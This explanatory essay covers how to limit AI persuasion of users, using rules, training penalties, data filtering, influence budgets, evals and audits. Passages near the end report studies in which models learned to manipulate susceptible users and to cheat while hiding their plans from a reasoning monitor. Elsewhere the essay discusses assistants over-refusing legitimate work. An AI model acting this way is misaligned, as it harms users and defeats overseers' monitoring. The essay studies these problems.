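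According to the moderators, the university first issued a formal warning to the lead researcher but judged the risks minimal and the findings too important to suppress. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports that the university later said the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the study began, so responsibility lay with the researchers. The researchers apologised and decided not to publish. The ethics committee said it would review such studies more strictly and consult online communities beforehand.

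### Whether review and appeal justify looser limits

Institutions have safeguards that a companion app lacks. Doctors and teachers have professional duties, supervisors review their work, and people can appeal decisions. In Colorado, for instance, people can appeal unemployment decisions to a judge, and state and federal teams check a random sample of decisions every quarter. One argument is that these safeguards make it safe for an AI to have more influence in an institution, because somebody else will catch its mistakes.

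A strict rule that stopped AI from changing professionals' minds would also preserve many bad decisions. Officials make many mistakes without AI, and Magesh and colleagues cite an estimate that 44% of refusals of American food benefits are incorrect. In the dermatology study, the AI's advice corrected nearly five errors for each one it introduced.

These are good reasons to let an assistant advise trained staff firmly. But the safeguards work less well against a small, consistent bias than against an obvious error. If the agency wrongly refuses 2,000 people, 10% of them appeal, and half of those appeals succeed, the agency corrects 100 decisions and leaves 1,900 wrong. People it wrongly approved have no reason to appeal. And a reviewer who uses the same assistant may repeat its error. Reviewers should therefore reach their own view before they see the AI's, as the dermatologists did.

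To appeal, people also need to know what to challenge. Since April 2026, the University of Zurich's guidelines on using AI, *Leitfaden zur Nutzung von KI-Systemen* (2026), have required staff to tell people when AI has contributed substantially to a decision about them. A benefits office could include the same notice in every refusal letter and state what the assistant advised.

Professional duties don't justify looser limits when no professional is present. The warehouse worker may read about the opt-out at midnight, and the patient may ask about her tablets on a Sunday. Nobody else sees those conversations, and neither person is likely to appeal a decision they believe they made themselves.

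## Building limits into an AI system

When no professional sees a conversation, any limit has to be built into the assistant. Developers can write rules for a model, change what its training rewards, leave some material out of its training data, or keep a running total of its influence on each person. With any of these methods, the system has to identify what kind of decision the user is making.

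### From context to response

Suppose the woman with the savings asks her bank's assistant whether to put £20,000 into the bank's fund. An assistant with a limit might go through four steps (the figures are invented):

1. It infers the context. She is deciding about her own money, the bank profits if she agrees, and she could sell the fund within days. But in March she mentioned that she hoped to buy a flat this year.
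2. It estimates the influence of the replies it could give. It can't predict how far a reply will move her in particular, so it relies on the bank's randomised tests with earlier customers. Recommending the fund raised the share who gave up insured savings by 12 percentage points compared with a neutral fact sheet. Comparing the options evenly raised it by 4.
3. It compares these figures with the threshold, which is 10 points for most customers and 3 for those who will need their money soon.
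4. It responds. Under the 10-point threshold, it can compare the options but not recommend the fund. Under the 3-point threshold even the comparison has too much influence, so it gives her the fact sheet and offers a call with an adviser.

The right response therefore depends on whether she still wants the flat. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that OpenAI added rules for such cases to its Model Spec in October 2026. A model should not use a memory merely because it has one, since it may be out of date. It should keep what the user said separate from what it inferred. If something is unclear or sensitive, or a mistake would have serious consequences, it should state its assumption or ask. For example, an agent that pays bills automatically should check with the user when a payee's bank details have changed. The bank's assistant could likewise ask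 whether she still wants the flat, which would take her a few seconds to answer.

An assistant at its threshold has several possible responses, and it can combine them:

| Response | When it suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Give balanced reasons | She can weigh the options herself | A longer answer, which may still leave something out |
| Disclose an aim | The operator gains from her choice | People often act on the advice anyway |
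| Delay | She can't undo the choice and may learn something in the meantime | Harmful if the matter is urgent |
| Refer her to a person | The stakes are high or the assistant lacks facts | Staff time, and she may not make the call |
| Decline | Nothing could justify the influence, as with encouraging self-harm | Someone with a good reason for asking gets no help |

#### The cost of misjudging context

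An assistant will refuse legitimate work if it treats a novelist's request for a con man's patter as an attempt at real fraud. It may also talk a patient out of treatment she needs if it mistakes her "hypothetical" question about stopping her tablets for idle curiosity.

How hard a system should look for risky contexts depends on what it does when it finds one. Suppose 500 of a bank's 10,000 customers will need their money within a year, and failing to notice one of them costs her £400 on average. Asking any other customer about her plans wastes £5 of her time, while refusing to discuss the fund costs her £50 in lost advice. The bank can choose between two detectors:

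| | Catches 90%, wrongly flags 10% | Catches 98%, wrongly flags 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Customers missed | 50 | 10 |
| Customers flagged needlessly | 950 | 2,850 |
| Cost of errors if the assistant asks a question | £24,750 | £18,250 |
| Cost of errors if the assistant refuses | £67,500 | £146,500 |

The more sensitive detector is better if a flag leads to a question, but it does more than twice as much harm as the less sensitive one if a flag leads to a refusal. An assistant should therefore need less evidence to ask a question than to refuse.

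### Written rules

OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes supporting human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that a model may take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively. Most of the rules are defaults that operators and users can change.

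In the previous version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) promised not to let anyone use its models for manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. Mowshowitz (2026) compared that version with the updated one in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found these red lines unchanged.

The new version also covers people who may regret what they ask for. A model can point out that someone might later regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its "prediction of what the user might eventually decide" as a decision she has already made. The bank's assistant could warn the woman that people about to buy a home often regret tying up their deposit, but it could not withhold the fund because it expected her to regret it. This is a sensible use of the reflection test because it gives her something to consider and leaves the choice to her.

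Anthropic relies more on character and judgement than on rules in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, which sets it apart from the previous approach. It wants Claude to change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments, and appeals to emotion or self-interest that are accurate and relevant. As a check during a conversation, Claude should suspect that it is manipulating someone if it is trying to influence them in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing, or that would upset them if they found out.

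This effectively runs the disclosure test in advance. Before the woman moved her money, it could have caught the assistant's failure to mention a cheaper fund. But it works only if the model detects the omission and correctly predicts her reaction.

#### When the operator has an aim

The two companies also restrict what a bank can tell its assistant to do. Under OpenAI's chain of command, an operator's instructions normally outrank a user's. But according to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update*, the February 2025 Model Spec barred operators from presenting an assistant as neutral while it secretly pushed an agenda. The bank could still have its assistant recommend the fund openly, or specialise in the bank's own products. Under Anthropic's constitution, operators can limit what Claude does for users but cannot have it manipulate them against their own interests,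 for instance with false urgency.

A model might also manipulate people for what it took to be their own good. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the company tries to prevent this by treating the benefit of humanity as its own goal rather than one for its models to pursue autonomously.

#### Whether models follow the rules

Neither document gives a measure of influence or a numerical threshold, so the model has to judge how much influence is too much. Examples could help, but Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and teach little about difficult cases. Most people would agree on how to handle the angry email, but it is harder to say what an assistant should do when a customer asks for a frank opinion and the honest answer would strongly influence her and profit the bank.

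Models don't always follow the rules either. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements from the developers' published rules, using the developers' own models as judges, and found gaps in compliance of up to 20%. It also cites an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering, which OpenAI's rules already prohibited.

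### Changing what training rewards

If a developer rewards a model for completed transfers, a written rule has to counteract what the model learned from that reward. Two proposals change the reward instead.

Micah Carroll and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, penalise a system for changing what people want. They train a model on records of past behaviour to predict how users' preferences would change under a new recommender. They then compare the prediction with a "safe" change, such as how the preferences would have developed without the system. In simplified form, the training maximises:

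score = expected reward − λ × *D*

Here *D* is the distance between the predicted and the safe preferences, and λ sets how heavily that distance counts. In tests with simulated users, the penalised recommenders avoided manipulative behaviour and still held the users' interest.

Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, take away the reward for changing the user's mind. They treat some things, such as a person's preferences, as "delicate", meaning that the system should not use them as a means to an end. Let *R* be the reward, *a* the reply and *M*(*a*) the user's state of mind after it. Ordinary training maximises the expected value of *R*(*a*, *M*(*a*)). A path-specific objective instead maximises the expected value of:

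*R*(*a*, *M*(*a*₀))

where *a*₀ is a neutral baseline reply. The system gets credit for what the reply achieves directly, as if the user's mind had stayed where the baseline would have left it.

An invented example shows how the two methods differ:

| Reply | Direct reward | Reward from changing her mind | Total reward | Change in preferences (*D*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral fact sheet | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
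| Honest explanation | 6 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| Scare story | 2 | 10 | 12 | 10 |

Ordinary training favours the scare story. With the penalty, the honest explanation scores highest only if λ is between about 0.67 and 0.75. Below that range the scare story scores highest, and above it the fact sheet does. If the scare story changed her preferences less than the explanation did, the explanation would not score highest at any value of λ. A path-specific objective favours the explanation without tuning λ, because it counts only the direct rewards of 5, 6 and 2.

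However, both methods also discourage welcome changes of mind. Like a cap on total influence, the penalty applies to a useful lesson just as it does to a scare. The path-specific objective doesn't penalize the lesson, but it gives no credit for what she learned. If half of the explanation's reward of 8 came from changing her mind, the explanation would score 4, less than the fact sheet. The problem is worse for a tutor or a chatbot that corrects conspiracy theories, since their main purpose is to change minds.

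One solution is to protect only part of a person's state of mind. The bank could treat the woman's fear as delicate but reward its assistant for improving her knowledge of fees. That would require the system's model of her to separate fear from knowledge, which is hard because learning about a fund's worst year changes both.

A path-specific objective also doesn't discourage accidental influence. It removes the incentive to frighten her, but a reply that happens to frighten her loses no points. The penalty would lower that reply's score, so a penalty is the better choice where people's preferences are easy to disturb by accident.

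### Withholding material on human weaknesses

In *Here’s How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us*, law professor Martin Skladany proposes intervening earlier, with "datarails", a legal ban on training AI models on research in behavioural economics and neuroscience. The ban would cover subjects such as framing, loss aversion, herd behaviour and anchoring (the pull of the first number a person sees). He argues mainly that developers can't foresee every trick for getting around a filter on a model's output, but they can check a data set before they use it.

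He would allow exceptions for medical research and for educational tools kept separate from other systems. To enforce the ban, governments could inspect random samples of training data and pay hackers who got a model to reveal forbidden material.

Filtering training data can work for narrow technical subjects. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological weapons from the training data of a small language model. The filtered model resisted extensive attempts to teach it the subject afterwards and showed no obvious loss of other abilities. But it could still use such information when someone supplied it in the prompt. Similarly, a bank could get around the filtering of persuasion techniques by pasting a guide to anchoring into its assistant's instructions.

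Knowledge of human weaknesses is also much more widespread than knowledge of how to make a weapon. A model can learn how guilt works from novels, advertisements and family arguments on internet forums. Skladany concedes that AI might discover these weaknesses from the way people communicate, but argues that this doesn't justify doing nothing.

Even if the ban worked, it would probably reduce AI's influence only slightly, since models in the earlier experiments persuaded people best with facts and could steer them without any list of psychological tactics. The ban would also have a serious drawback, since a model without information about anchoring could not warn a customer that a salesman was using it on her.

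It would be more useful to restrict records of which pitch worked on which customer. Few people would miss that data, and an assistant can learn much more from it than from a textbook about how to exploit a particular person.

### Cumulative persuasion budgets

The *Constructive Alignment* proposal would cap an AI's total influence on a person over time. *Persuasion Exposure Budgeting*, from the technology research institute Envisioning, describes a broader scheme that also covers advertisements, recommendations and notifications. The system would score each message on how personalised and emotionally manipulative it was and how often such messages appeared. People who reached their limit would get a cooling-off period or a wider range of sources, or the system would ask for their explicit consent before sending anything more intense. Envisioning rates the idea's readiness at 2 out of 9 and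 mentions pilot programmes without naming any.

#### Net or gross change

Suppose an assistant raises the woman's appetite for risk by 5 points on Monday and lowers it by 5 on Thursday:

net change = |5 − 5| = 0

gross change = |5| + |−5| = 10

A net budget counts no influence, because she ended where she started. That is misleading if she locked her savings away on Tuesday, before the change was reversed. A gross budget counts both changes against the assistant's limit, even if Monday's came from a mistake and Thursday's from correcting it. With a gross limit of 8, the assistant could mislead her but not fully reverse the effect.

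Measurement error is also a problem for gross budgets. Suppose the assistant has no effect, but the woman's ratings vary from one conversation to the next with a standard deviation of 15 points. The average size of a random change is about 12 points, so the gross total after ten conversations would be around 120. The error would affect the net total less, because that total depends only on her first and last ratings.

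A bank could measure net change across groups of customers to look for slow drift, and separately check what its assistant told a customer just before any large transfer. To limit repeated pressure, it could count the assistant's actions rather than try to measure the customer's feelings. It might let the assistant bring up a particular fund only twice a month unless the customer asks about it. The bank could count these mentions exactly, and corrections would not count toward the limit.

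#### Keeping the record

If the bank's assistant, a shopping chatbot and a companion app each push the woman 6 points towards taking more risk, each stays within a limit of 10 points, but together they move her 18 points. Detecting this would require a shared record.

Such a record would be dangerous because it would contain her conversations about money, health and politics, along with evidence of what had changed her mind. Anyone who stole it would know which arguments to use on her. OpenAI's new rules on context instead limit where a model can reveal what a user has told it. KIberblick explains that if a user has told a model she is pregnant, an email it drafts to her colleagues must not reveal this. A shared persuasion record would routinely move information between parts of a user's life that she might want to keep separate.

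Keeping the record on her own phone would reduce the risk of a leak, but each company would still have to report its influence honestly. A shared budget would also make useful advice compete with advertising. If shopping apps used up her budget by mid-month, her doctor's assistant might be unable to encourage her to get vaccinated. A health exemption would solve that case, but every vitamin seller would have a reason to claim it.

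For now, a budget for persuasion makes most sense within a single product and for a single kind of decision. It would miss the combined effect of several products, but that seems a smaller problem than tracking everything that persuades a person.

### Evidence from tests, labels and audits

#### Willingness to persuade on harmful topics

FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, tests whether models will try to persuade people of harmful things. Its Attempt-to-Persuade Eval (APE) prompts a model to argue for positions ranging from "cake is better than pie" to support for terrorism, and counts how often the model tries. In August 2025, leading models nearly always refused direct requests for help with a crime, but many complied when told to persuade someone else to commit one.

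In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on newer models, which their developers have since replaced. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried to persuade anyone on clearly harmful topics. Google's Gemini 3 Pro nearly always tried, although the older Gemini 2.5 Pro had tried only 35% of the time.

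Developers can reduce this behaviour to almost nothing, as the GPT and Claude results show, but Gemini's result shows that a new release can undo the improvement. Gemini's rate also varied with the settings: it fell to 75% with a simpler prompt and was about 25% when the model reasoned for longer. A developer would therefore have to repeat the test for each release and each setting that customers can choose.

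Google DeepMind's outside testers had found few overtly harmful replies from Gemini 3 Pro. Kowal and colleagues may have got such a different result because they asked the model to persuade someone, and a test of ordinary harmful questions can miss that kind of request.

APE measures how willing models are to attempt persuasion on extreme subjects, so it is little help in predicting how a model would pursue a bank's hidden sales target. A model that refuses to recruit terrorists may also still agree to other objectionable requests. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 15–20% of requests to argue for conspiracy theories or for undermining human control of AI.

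#### Labels and speed limits

Labeling a message as AI-written seems to do little to reduce its influence. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. They told some participants that an AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages moved opinion by 9.7 points on average. Nearly 95% of the people who saw a label believed it, but the labels didn't significantly change how far opinion moved.

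Labels still have some value, because people may want to know what they are talking to even if knowing doesn't change how much it persuades them. But an operator should not count a label as a safeguard against persuasion.

Slowing the AI down works better. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the paper on the champion debaters, reports that limiting the AI's replies to human length and speed cut its effect on opinion from roughly 14 points to 10, while people kept talking to it for about as many turns. An operator can apply this limit without inferring the context or what anyone is thinking. However, it works mainly by reducing the number of facts the AI gives, so it weakens good explanations as well as bad ones, and most of the effect on opinion remains.

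#### Audits

An auditor can check whether an operator keeps to its own limit, but the criteria have to fit the context. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* gives the example of surveillance cameras, which call for different measures in a prison, an airport and a school. Similarly, an auditor might accept a daily reminder from a clinic's assistant but object to the same reminder from a bank's. The paper also presents a framework for training reviewers. Its designers acknowledge the criticism that checklists encourage box-ticking, so they have trainees debate which concerns are serious. They have not measured whether audits reduce manipulation.

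New York City's experience with hiring software suggests that an audit requirement can fail when companies decide whether it applies to them. Since 2023 the city has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish yearly bias audits. In *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. The others had not necessarily broken the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether it covers their tools. A bank that could decide for itself whether a conversation was high-stakes could avoid requirements in the same way, so a regulator or an independent auditor should decide.

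Auditors also need transcripts. As *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* notes, logs improve accountability but create privacy risks. A bank could limit these risks by keeping a random sample of conversations with names removed and deleting the rest. The sample would be enough to estimate how often the bank's assistant used manipulative cues, but if a customer complained, the bank might already have deleted her transcript.

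### Gaming the measure

A model trained to score well on a measure may learn to satisfy the measure without changing the behaviour that the measure is meant to track. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained models to earn approval from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate susceptible users and behave normally with the rest, even when only 2% of users were susceptible. The researchers also tried having another AI model filter out manipulative replies during training. This helped in some settings, but in others the models learned subtler manipulation.

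In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model whenever its written reasoning showed a plan to cheat on programming tasks. The model kept cheating but stopped writing down its plans.

A bank that trained its assistant to avoid the eight manipulative cues might likewise end up with one that misled customers by omission. The bank should keep some measures out of training, such as interviews with customers after full disclosure, and use them only to check the result. If the assistant uses fewer cues but customers report as much regret as before, the training has probably taught it to avoid detection.

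Operators can also get around a limit. A bank might classify most transfers as easily reversible, or keep its assistant neutral and then email customers the sales pitch an hour later. Measuring what customers eventually do, across all the bank's channels, would show the email's effect.

### The charge of censorship

Limits on influence can also suppress legitimate argument. If an AI makes an unusually good case for abolishing inheritance tax, a cap on how much it can change people's beliefs would restrict the argument because it is good. Rules that demand balance are difficult too, because somebody has to decide which views deserve to be included. Refusing to discuss a subject also influences people, usually in favour of whatever they already believe.

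Developers can avoid much of this by basing the limit on who asked for the argument and who knows about it. If a user asks for the strongest case against the tax, the assistant should write it and leave the other side out. If she asks whether the country should abolish the tax, it should give her the main arguments for and against. If a campaign group runs the assistant, it can argue the group's case as long as it tells her whose case it is. These rules let her hear every argument against the tax while preventing anyone from covertly arguing against it in a conversation she believes is neutral.

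Refusals on particular subjects are harder to defend, except on the most extreme subjects, such as terrorist recruitment, where refusing doesn't prevent any worthwhile debate. A model that refuses to argue for conspiracy theories can't help historians, novelists or researchers who study how to correct those theories. It could instead write the argument for someone who asks to read it, but refuse to use it on a person who doesn't know what the model is doing.

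The danger grows when a government draws up the list of subjects. Skladany argues that datarails are practical because China has scrubbed discussion of Tiananmen Square from its internet. Critics could use the same example to show how a government might abuse the power to decide what AI models may learn. A law against hidden sales targets and invented deadlines is harder for officials to abuse, because they can enforce it without deciding which subjects people may discuss.
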